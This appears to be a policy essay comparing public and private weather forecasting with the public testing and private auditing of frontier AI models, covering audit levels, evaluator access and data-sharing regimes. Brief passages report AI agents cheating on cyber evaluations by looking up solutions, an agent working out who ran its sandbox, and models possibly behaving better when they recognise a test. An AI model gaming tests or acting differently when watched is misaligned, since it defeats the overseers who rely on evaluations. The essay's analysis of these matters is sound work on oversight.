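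Besides warnings, the committee still wanted the Bureau to provide a simple, high-quality forecast for the general public, special forecasts for the safety of air and sea navigation, and special information for individual farmers. The exception for aviation suited the two members from airlines, although there is a decent safety argument for it. The committee also wanted a larger budget for the Bureau, partly so that it could take over work from the military. According to the National Research Council, most of the recommendations eventually took effect, though the department never set up the proposed committee to review complaints.

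*Compendium of NOAA Policies* (Barber, 1985) reprints a May 1970 rule that shows how the Bureau later separated public from private services in practice. The Bureau would generally not start a river forecast for a point that interested only one business. It could make an exception if it needed that forecast to predict conditions downstream, or if the business supplied observations in return.

Specialised public services nevertheless survived. *The Congress Should Clearly Define the National Weather Service's Role* (Staats, 1978), a report by the head of Congress's audit office, found that they took about $32 million of a $185 million budget and supported other federal agencies in fields such as aviation, farming and forestry. Congress had never specified how extensive these services should be. The weather service's full-time staff and inflation-adjusted budget were about the same in 1977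 as in 1967, so it had met rising demand for basic services by cutting specialised ones. The division of labour was therefore based partly on principle and partly on a shortage of staff and money.

Later in 1978 the National Weather Service updated its policy on private forecasting. It would supply its products to all firms without discrimination, and firms would provide the specialised services. (A 1991 policy added a promise not to compete with them.)

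The disputes went on, and Pielke blames the law of 1890, which requires the service both to warn of storms and to help agriculture and commerce. A frost forecast for fruit growers helps agriculture, but a consultant may lose several customers because of it.

### What "Fair Weather" would keep public

Not all private firms accepted in 2003 that the weather service should publish forecasts. The committee behind *Fair Weather* disagreed with the sceptics in the National Academies' *Improving the Effectiveness of the Weather Enterprise*, the chapter that contains its recommendations. Recommendations 1 to 3 concern how the public and private sides should consult and make decisions. Recommendation 4 lists what the service should keep doing:

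- collect data and ensure their quality
- issue forecasts, warnings and advisories
- give everyone unrestricted access to publicly funded observations, analyses, model results and forecasts, promptly and at the lowest possible cost

The committee included forecasts because the service has to make them anyway to warn of storms, and the public has already paid for them. Withholding them would repeat the loss in the pricing example. The same reasoning applies to a public institute that tests an AI model to advise ministers. Once it has the result, it can publish it at little extra expense, though publishing could do harm if the result would help an attacker.

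The committee also wanted the government to keep the long-term archive of observations, since studies of a changing atmosphere need an unbroken record and a lasting commitment to pay for it. An archive of AI test results would also be useful, because without one it is hard to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than last year's or whether the tests have changed.

This reasoning does not show where the core should end, because a public body can produce many things in preparing a warning, including some that firms sell. The National Research Council considered rules that the economists Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag wrote in 2000 for a computer industry association. The economists approved of governments providing public data and supporting basic research, but advised caution about adding specialised value to that data and substantial caution about entering markets where firms already operated.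 The Council found these rules too general to settle particular cases.

### Free tools for AI testing

Britain's AI Security Institute has probably come closest to building such a core for AI. It made its testing software, Inspect, public in May 2024, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Evaluators use Inspect to give a model a structured task of several steps, score the result and keep a log that others can check. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests of skills such as coding and reasoning. In June 2026 the institute also released an engineering playbook, which covers the less visible work of containing untrusted code, controlling what researchers spend on calls to models, and running very large models.

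The package record for the AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software. A commercial tester can therefore build a paid service on Inspect, much as an American forecaster can build one on public weather data.

Apollo Research gave up its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. The pricing example would lead us to expect these savings, since each group would otherwise pay for much the same software. However, the accounts come from the institute's own announcement, and there is no estimate of what the whole field saves.

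Inspect resembles a free design for a weather station. The equivalent of a national network's readings would be test results, and public bodies publish some of those too. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber skills. Such results are harder to reuse than temperature readings. The institute has found that an AI agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power, so a published score means little without the test settings.

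A hospital that wants to know whether a model can safely summarise its patients' notes needs a more tailored test. A firm could run the test on Inspect, add the hospital's own notes and sell the results. Under the standard in the 1948 letter, a public institute could write a test suite for hospitals in general but should leave the study of one hospital's system to the firm. The experience of the 1950s suggests that officials would soon disagree about which work counts as general.

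### Who should write the shared tests

Civil servants do not have to write every test in a public core. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares four ways to develop an evaluation.

| Who develops it | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| An AI safety institute alone | Security, independence, access to classified information | Expensive; does little to help other evaluators grow |
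| An institute together with contracted experts | Specialist skill, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Outside groups with grants from an institute or AI companies | Freedom to experiment; several groups can repeat one another's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI company itself | Great expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest; less oversight |

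The memo lists eight criteria for choosing among these, though its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent the evaluation is, and how important it is that the test's developer wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what testing skills it takes, and how easily a public body could verify that the evaluation works.

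Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two steps. They first ask who can develop the evaluation, which rules out anyone without the necessary skill, clearance, access or money. Among those left, they ask who would be quickest and who is independent enough, given how bad the harm could be. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice a faulty test.

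The memo's examples show that who should develop a test can vary within one field. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may require classified knowledge and deep access to the model, so a public institute should develop it in-house. An uplift study of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological information needs neither, so the memo favours paying several outside groups, and perhaps also requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. It favours the same approach for tests of cyber misuse that work from outside the model.

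The scheme is more useful for AI than the Weather Bureau's old question about how many customers a service had, because it covers secrecy and conflicts of interest. However, it gives no method for weighing the criteria against one another. For example, urgency may favour assessment by the AI company, which knows its model best, while the company's conflict of interest is a reason to choose another assessor. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that they have not written a detailed algorithm for such decisions.

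Grants to outside groups seem the best fit for a public core if the terms require the groups to share what they build. Otherwise, they may restrict access to it. In 2002, for example, the University of Oklahoma's meteorology department announced that it would limit access to real-time forecasts it had developed with both federal and private money, to protect its private partners. According to the National Research Council, the department later reconsidered.

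Firms that build on public material also take on a legal risk. According to the National Academies' *Legal, Social, Policy, and Economic Framework*, American courts usually reject claims against the federal government over faulty weather information because the government has immunity. Private forecasters don't, so they limit their liability by contract and buy insurance, even when they are passing on the government's information. A commercial AI tester that relied on a flawed public test might well face the same risk. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes could temporarily take on liability for outside evaluators, which would make entering the field less risky.

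### Which parts can be open

Publishing a set of questions about nerve agents with an expert's answers would help a poisoner. Models may also learn published questions, which makes even harmless ones less useful for testing. An agent with internet access could easily cheat by looking up a published solution. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

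These are good reasons to keep some tests secret, but the case for a public core still holds. In the pricing example, the small users need a suite they can afford, and they can use it without seeing the questions. A public institute could keep the questions, run them on any model that an evaluator or developer submits, and report the score. Weather services already accept a similar arrangement when they exchange data between countries. They share a basic set freely and may restrict the rest.

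The parts of a core could then be open to different degrees:

- Testing software, statistical methods and reporting standards can be open to everyone.
- Tests of ordinary skills can be mostly open, with some questions held back. If a model gets 80% of the published questions right but only 55% of hidden ones that are equally hard, it has probably seen the published ones.
- Tests that use a safe substitute for a dangerous task can be partly open. Much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, Thurnherr and colleagues point out, because a test can measure how well a model helps with laboratory methods and troubleshooting. An institute could publish the design and a few examples.
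- Questions and answers that would help an attacker should stay with the institute, which can still publish its general method and most of its scores.
- Tests built on classified information have to stay with people who hold a clearance.

Open software carries some risk, because a model that had learned Inspect's public code might recognise a test more easily and behave better than it would elsewhere. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described how an agent inside one of its sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) had worked out the name of the organisation running it. This risk is a reason for some evaluators to have their own private test environments as well as the shared one.

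Publishing a method may also reveal more than it used to. In October the institute published a study of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, such as a scientific paper. If they can, a detailed description of a tool is nearly as sensitive as its code, and an institute should review both before release.

Hidden tests do change the economics, because each run takes staff and computing time, while a published suite can be copied for free. If the institute offered free runs, a queue would probably soon form, and the twenty small users might wait a long time behind the big AI developers. The institute could instead charge what a run costs, just as American agencies may charge for distributing public data but not for collecting them. At $5,000 a run, all thirty users in the example could still afford the test.

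## The case for private auditors under public supervision

It takes an audit to find out whether a developer follows its own safety rules, because a public test suite does not show this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, should do most of this work. Governments would decide who may be an auditor, set minimum standards and punish negligent or misleading audits. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a company certify too much of its own work.

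The paper has more than forty authors, some of whom work for organisations that could carry out such audits or sell related services, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. This is a reason to examine closely the claim that governments could not carry out the audits themselves.

### Why not leave the auditing to government?

One reason to use private auditors is that most governments have trouble hiring and keeping people with the specialised skills needed to examine AI systems, which change quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that people who join AI companies straight from a PhD frequently receive twice the maximum that the US government can pay most of its workers, and that senior researchers receive at least five times that maximum. A senior researcher who moved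 to CAISSI would therefore give up at least 80% of that income. Federal hiring rules also slow recruitment, and some researchers own shares in AI companies, which complicates taking a government job.

The pay gap is a good argument against making every assessor a civil servant, but a weaker one against public assessment. The Federation uses these figures to argue for a national AI laboratory, funded by the Commerce Department and run by an outside organisation, that could compete with industry for staff. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, though recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up. The Federation also observes that many top industry researchers have looked for university posts, at drastically lower salaries, for more freedom in their research. Private auditors have to hire from the same small pool, and a non-profit such as METR cannot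 offer its staff shares.

Some of the best evidence for outside scrutiny also comes from governments. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the British and American institutes as evidence that such scrutiny leads developers to fix real faults.

Their other argument is that government auditing would concentrate power. Governments will regulate AI companies, enforce the rules and set national security policy in any case. If they also did the auditing, one institution would control most of AI oversight. Private auditors have different incentives and would make different mistakes.

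Leicht, who writes about AI policy, took this argument further in a September 2026 essay. Leicht wants outside evaluators to work inside the AI companies permanently, where they would follow the staff's internal messages, look through logs and ask executives for meetings. Leicht thinks it would be too intrusive for government officials to do this, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese companies. Outside evaluators could also work for whichever department ends up in charge of AI, whereas an expert staff built up at Commerce may have nothing to do if the Treasury is put in charge. That worry seems reasonable, since CAISSI has had three names and has no statute behind it.

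However, power spreads only if there are several capable auditors. Leicht considers METR the closest to a complete auditor and thinks Apollo Research is approaching that point. Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time, so the stopgap is for the White House to tell companies, by telephone if necessary, to give the evaluators access. Evaluators who got access this way would not be very independent of the government.

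### What an auditor would examine

Suppose an auditor tests a company's main chatbot for a month and correctly concludes that it is safe. The conclusion could still mislead people about the company:

- The company may use a more dangerous model internally, or supply one with weaker safeguards to a particular customer.
- It may change the chatbot the following week, for example by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter.
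- Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions together.
- The public product may be secure while thieves can reach the servers that store the model itself.

Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes "abstraction errors", because the auditor treats one part of the company as if it were the whole. To avoid them, auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. The hardware matters because even a secret training run needs chips.

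The auditors would look for deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The proposal does not cover broad social changes, such as the effect of AI on the economy.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit can stop at the company's own documents or go as far as taking its chips apart. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far a given audit went. The costs and dates below are the paper's estimates from January 2026.

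| Level | Duration | Main access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents about it | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; interviews across the company | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
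| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, including its internal workings; training data; internal messages about safety; any relevant member of staff | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all infrastructure; inspections of buildings and hardware at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with large investments |

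Take a company that claims never to release a model until its safety team has approved the results of its hacking tests.

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests on the model and reads the company's account of the approval process. After three weeks, it might report finding no evidence that the model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. It would notice an obvious gap, such as no record of an approval that company policy requires. But because it largely trusts what the company tells it, it would probably not notice if staff had written an approval after the release.

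An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. It can catch sloppiness and selective reporting of favorable results, and it could confirm that the company followed the approval process for this release. It would miss problems in parts of the company it had not sampled, and it would probably miss a sophisticated fraud.

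At AAL-3, the auditor may examine anything and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. It could confirm that the company had done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size by accounting for the company's computing power. Someone who had compromised the monitoring equipment could still fool the auditor.

In an AAL-4 audit, the auditors would assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. The paper suggests that the US and China might need audits at this level to verify an agreement on AI safety.

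Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for systems within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even AAL-1 audits were new at the time, and Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first.

The paper stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that AAL-2 audits of six companies would cost at least about $6 million. That is more than half of what CAISI could receive for all of fiscal 2026, but a trivial sum for the largest AI companies. The dates look optimistic, because the same paper says that AAL-3 was very difficult at best at the time of writing and that AAL-4 was infeasible.

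Findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year and again after a major release or a serious incident, and they would use software to watch for day-to-day changes. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### Who would supervise the auditors

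The proposal has two layers of supervision. Evaluators themselves would set up an accreditation programme, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Accreditation would become necessary at AAL-2, where auditors would also face stricter rules on independence. (By AAL-3, the money would have to come from somebody other than the company under examination.)

An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would oversee this programme. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to register, inspect and discipline the private firms that audit listed companies. The board is a non-profit corporation whose rules must be approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator. The AI version would also be a non-profit whose standards need the government's final approval, and it could hold auditors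 to account by withdrawing their accreditation.

A non-profit board can pay more than the civil service, which may be part of its appeal. It would still need people who can tell whether an auditor has tested a model properly, and they are scarce everywhere. Leicht admits that the government will need some expertise to oversee the evaluators, but thinks this is a bit easier than overseeing the training of frontier models. That seems right, since a supervisor can inspect a sample of audits, while the auditors have to keep up with every major release. But the board would also make the final decision on who may audit, so some of the power that Brundage and colleagues want to spread out would again be concentrated in one body.

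Financial auditing has a mixed record. It shows that private firms can examine highly confidential material under professional rules, but it also has what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud while auditors promise much less. The gap could easily be wider for AI. Someone who reads that a company has passed a safety audit is unlikely to ask whether it was AAL-1 or AAL-3, although only the second would catch most concealment.

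### Regulatory markets and verification organisations

A more radical version would leave even the detailed rules to private firms. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed it in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulator would write these rules and check that its customers followed them, and it could lose its licence if it failed to deliver the outcomes.

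The government might, for example, set a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles for self-driving cars. One regulator might rely on simulations and another on monitoring cars on the road, and after a few years the crash figures would show which approach worked better. The design depends on such figures, which hardly exist for rare disasters such as a biological weapons attack.

American legislatures have taken up a milder form, the independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is a private, expert body that checks whether AI systems meet safety standards. The main promoter of IVOs is Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored the California bill.

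California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating IVOs. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The registry will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

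Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the IVO scheme as voluntary, and the registry restricts who may carry out audits but does not require anyone to buy one. OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. That objection is fair for companies that sell the same software everywhere, but California might have waited a long time for a national standard. In November Newsom released a roadmap for carrying out the state's new AI laws, and Fathom (2026) said it reflected many of the group's recommendations.

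Virginia acted earlier but did less. Its law of April 2026, which Fathom (2026) celebrated as a first, tells the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate the development of an IVO framework. The two chambers passed it by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0. The law does not create any verification organisations, so Leicht's remark that "a few states" have deployed the approach is an overstatement, at least for Virginia.

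### The White House accord

At the federal level, the United States has the private auditors of this model without the public supervision. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of each company:

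1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

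Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal requirements, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement.

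The accord had no dates until officials met the companies again on 3 December. SpaceX, which owns xAI, replaced it in the list of companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

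Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards to audit against. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December is also unlikely to have a report by the end of January, since an AAL-1 audit typically takes at least a few weeks and an AAL-2 audit takes months. The board committees will probably hold their first reviews without an audit report.

The auditor's task has become vaguer, too. The accord calls for an assessment of whether the company's controls work. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* calls for an auditor "to monitor model safety". A company could read that as permission to have only its models tested, and not its procedures.

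The accord also does not define a qualified auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not explain what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then issue a favourable report on them. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The article discloses that Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which also audits technology companies, called for rules as well, arguing in part that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them (*I audit tech companies for a living*, Federal News Network, 2026).

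Both firms would probably gain from a rule that required accreditation, because they have experience of getting it. But they are right that the accord leaves a gap, since its one page of text and one of signatures don't define "independent". Their commercial interest matters more in judging their remedy. Desai accepts that AI assurance needs technical evaluators, who know how models fail, as well as assurance professionals, who know how to check a company's controls. If only assurance professionals could easily get accredited, the scheme might exclude the people best able to find a dangerous capability.

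Buyers of AI assurance also have trouble judging auditors. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Brown would build accreditation first. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that in every engagement she has helped the client define what counts as good. That may be sensible for a car's navigation assistant, for which no standard test exists, but it would be much less reassuring if OpenAI and its auditor set the pass mark together.

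California's registry may eventually help, but it does not have to open until two years after the six companies are due to hire their auditors. It also covers only audits of compliance with state law, which may not include audits under the accord.

### How far private weather firms are a precedent

The history of private weather forecasting supports part of this case. Private forecasters can tailor a service to one customer, such as a power plant in a hurricane's path, and deliver it quickly. They can also introduce new products without waiting for a legislature to approve funding. AI auditors with the same freedom might have a test ready within weeks of a new kind of AI agent appearing, and speed matters more in AI than in weather forecasting.

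Private weather firms do not certify their clients' safety to the public. A firm that warns a power plant about a hurricane does not assure the neighbours that the plant will survive it. The plant's operator also wants an accurate forecast, because a wrong one could be expensive, whereas an AI company may prefer a lenient auditor to an accurate one. Accounting and product testing offer better precedents for private firms that vouch for somebody else's safety or honesty, and Brundage and colleagues mostly look to those fields.

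An accreditation scheme for private AI auditors could copy much of Japan's permit system for private weather forecasters, including its state examination. However, Japan's weather agency also makes its own forecasts, so it has the data and skill to recognise a bad permit holder. A government that left all AI testing to private auditors might soon lack the data and skill to recognise a bad auditor.

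## Who controls the data and access to the models

Weather forecasters need observations from far outside their own country, because next week's weather in Poland may still be over the Atlantic. AI evaluators need access to the model, whether they are public institutes, free testing services or private auditors. Even without a law, whoever supplies the observations or the model can decide who gets to do the assessing by setting a price, a condition or a deadline.

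### How the free exchange of weather data nearly ended

Weather services have long shared their observations with one another. The International Meteorological Organization, which preceded the WMO, dates from 1873. According to Zillman (2019), in *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40*, this tradition came under severe pressure only in the mid-1980s. Zillman represented Australia at the WMO from 1979 to 2004 and was the WMO's president for eight of those years, so this is an insider's account. It plainly favours free exchange.

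Governments in several parts of the world had begun to apply market methods to public services, and weather services that had cooperated closely began to compete. Suppose Norway's weather service gave its readings to Denmark's, and the Danes used them to sell forecasts to Norwegian shipping firms. Norway would be subsidising a competitor and might start to hold its readings back. Denmark might then do the same, and forecasts in both countries would get worse. Several kinds of restriction on data did appear, and by the early 1990s, Zillman writes, the WMO was "on the verge of an international data war".

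The WMO's 1991 congress and its executive council tried to separate "basic" weather services from "special" ones, but the council split. A working group then drew up several compromises, none of which satisfied both sides. The next congress opened on 30 May 1995 and gave the problem to a subgroup, which worked on it for weeks. The full congress adopted the subgroup's text, Resolution 40, on 21 June.

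### "Essential" and "additional" data

WMO's *Resolution 40 (Cg-XII)* divided weather data into two classes. Members "shall" give one another essential data without conditions and without charge, meaning at no more than the cost of copying and delivery. They "should" also provide additional data, but may restrict its re-export for commercial purposes outside the receiving country or its economic bloc. Researchers and teachers get both classes without charge for non-commercial work.

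The essential class includes readings every six hours from a basic network of land stations, all available reports from ships, buoys, aircraft and weather balloons, and severe-weather warnings. It also includes whatever satellite data the WMO and the satellite operators agree on. These data were meant to describe the atmosphere at a scale of about 200 kilometres and six to twelve hours. A service could therefore share enough for everyone's large-scale forecasts and still put conditions on the dense local readings that a commercial forecaster would pay for. This probably made the compromise acceptable to both sides.

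Enforcement of the resolution was weak. If a country ignored the conditions on additional data, the service that supplied the data could stop providing it. The resolution has no similar penalty for withholding essential data, and it recognises the right of governments to choose how much they release. Compliance with the requirement to share essential data depended mostly on each service's need for everyone else's observations.

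In 2021 the WMO replaced Resolution 40 with a Unified Data Policy, which keeps the two classes of data, now called "core" and "recommended", and extends them to seven fields, including oceans, ice and space weather (WMO, 2021). The core class includes forecasts from designated global models. The policy also covers data that governments buy from companies, since such purchases had become much more common since 1995. Under the policy, members should make sure that any core data they buy comes with a licence for free international exchange.

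The new policy keeps the principle separate from the detailed list of core data, which is in the WMO's technical regulations. WMO members can update the list without reopening the policy, although their congress must still approve the changes. According to WMO (2023), the duties to exchange particular data come from those regulations. This separation seems a sensible lesson from the 1995 dispute. Zillman says people who had been through it were so afraid of restarting it that they never tried to put free exchange into the WMO's founding convention.

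### How ECMWF gave up its licences

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental organisation, supported by 35 states, that runs a global weather model. In the 1980s those states asked it to license its forecasts. They wanted some return on public money, and each wanted its own weather service to remain the main distributor at home. ECMWF priced a licence by the number of weather variables, the area and the resolution. *From Licensing to Open Access* (Pidduck, Modigliani and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work or have worked for ECMWF, describes how the system worked and how it ended.

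Licences brought in about €135 million between 2014 and 2025, or roughly €11 million a year, which went into the centre's operating budget. The paper's introduction gives 2008 as the starting year for the same total, but its chart of annual revenue and the records behind it start in 2014, so the later date is probably right.

The ban on passing the data on was the hardest rule to enforce. ECMWF allowed customers to share a product widely only if nobody could recover the original data from it. A coloured wind map met this test, but a table of forecast temperatures for thousands of places did not, since a buyer could use it in place of a licence. Some customers made trivial changes to the data to get around the ban, and some built substantial businesses this way. ECMWF caught offenders more through reports from their competitors than through its own policing. Google has nonetheless adopted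 almost the same distinction for the experimental forecasts from its WeatherNext AI model. Under its terms, colouring, reformatting or compressing the data does not make a new product.

EU law increasingly favoured open data, and in December 2019 ECMWF's council decided to move to it gradually. The member states mostly supported the change but did not want to promise larger contributions before they knew what it would cost. So each year ECMWF set a limit on how far licence income could fall, worked out which data it could free within that limit, and checked the result. Every year it lost less revenue than it had forecast, so it finished the transition in October 2025, a year early.

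Anyone may now reuse and redistribute ECMWF's forecasts as long as they credit the source, which has made the policing unnecessary. ECMWF's models produce more than 400 terabytes a day, far more than it could send to everybody, so the free service offers only a selection of variables at a resolution of about 28 kilometres, with 9 kilometres planned from 2026. Customers who want more can pay for one of four tiers of delivery and support. The cheapest includes support during office hours and allows few changes to an order, while the most expensive includes support around the clock, access to the archive and delivery as soon as each forecast is ready.

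After six months, more than 93% of the organisations that had paid for licences still had a paid agreement. Of more than 480, fewer than 25 had left altogether. Pidduck and colleagues warn against reading too much into this:

- Agreements typically last a year, so some customers may simply not have reached their renewal date.
- The figure counts organisations and not euros. A company that moved to a cheaper tier still counts as a customer who stayed.
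- ECMWF cannot say what the transition cost, because it does not track costs by product.
- Its customers need forecasts quickly and have few alternatives, which may not be true of other public data.

Downloads of the free data from ECMWF's own portal rose from 833 terabytes in June 2025 to 1,292 in November, according to *Open Data Transition*, the centre's notice to users. The copy on Amazon's cloud gets more traffic than the portal.

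The early results suggest that an organisation can stop charging for information and still earn money from fast, reliable delivery. Until 2025, the licence let ECMWF decide which companies could build services on its full forecasts and how much of the data those companies could show to anyone else.

### American satellites and purchased data

In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed selling the government's weather satellites. A private owner would have sold observations back to the National Weather Service, which would have had little choice but to buy them. Congress banned the sale in the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984. The same law allowed a private operator to market images from Landsat, the government satellites that photograph the Earth's surface.

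The government stopped charging for archived Landsat images in 2008. Daily downloads then rose more than a hundredfold, and the estimated annual economic benefit was about a hundred times the lost revenue. Pidduck and colleagues take both figures from a 2019 study by Zhu and others. Downloads probably grew more than the number of users did, since a researcher who once bought a single image of a forest could now download every image of it. Those extra downloads are also useful, because a long series of images shows how the forest has changed.

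The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, now buys some observations from private satellite companies. For fiscal 2020, Congress gave NOAA $5 million to start buying radio occultation data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NOAA's Commercial Data Program*. The companies' satellites measure how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites, which reveals the air's temperature and moisture at different heights.

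The price NOAA pays for data depends partly on whom it may share the data with. NOAA's listed options include unlimited distribution and a licence to share the data with government bodies, weather centres, non-profits and academics, who may not pass it on. A variant of that licence opens the data to everyone after 24 hours.

In March 2022 NOAA began buying 6,000 atmospheric profiles a day from two companies, Spire and GeoOptics. Only public agencies and weather centres that had agreed to restrictions could get them in near real time. NOAA released them to everyone else after 24 hours, when they were still fine for research but nearly useless for forecasting the next day's weather. An American private forecaster could download the weather service's forecasts, which used such data, but could not get the new profiles in time to produce a rival forecast.

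NOAA does not always accept such limits. In January 2024 it bought the same number of profiles a day from Spire with unlimited distribution rights, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Data Program (CDP)*. In its guidance, NOAA (2024) lists keeping international commitments on access to observations among its principles for such purchases. But NOAA (2025) still included the menu of licences in its slides, so terms may vary between contracts. The Congressional Research Service describes a bill that would have NOAA open purchased data, as far as possible, to the whole American weather sector.

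### What AI developers let evaluators see

An AI developer has more control than Spire, because NOAA can look for another supplier and an evaluator of an unreleased model cannot.

Access to a model is also a matter of degree. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
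|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also train the model further on chosen data and see some internal values, such as how likely it thought each next word was | Substantial, such as test methods and how often safety filters fail | A release with a large jump in ability |
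| AL3, white-box | Inspect and change the model's internal workings | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A decision to release that depends on the result |

The kind of access an evaluator has to a model can change the conclusion of a risk assessment. Suppose a model fails 90 of 100 questions about making a toxin. An evaluator who can only ask questions can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the questions were badly phrased. An evaluator who can train the model further on a few relevant examples may find that it then gets 70 right. That would matter a great deal if thieves could steal the model and train it the same way.

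Developers have some good reasons for caution. An evaluator with grey-box access may work out the model's size and parts of its design, and a leaked record of successful attacks on its safeguards would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

Evaluators are also limited by time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed. But a longer window causes delay, and the developer may change the model in the meantime and release a version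 that nobody outside has tested. Evaluators could address this by repeating a short set of tests on the final version.

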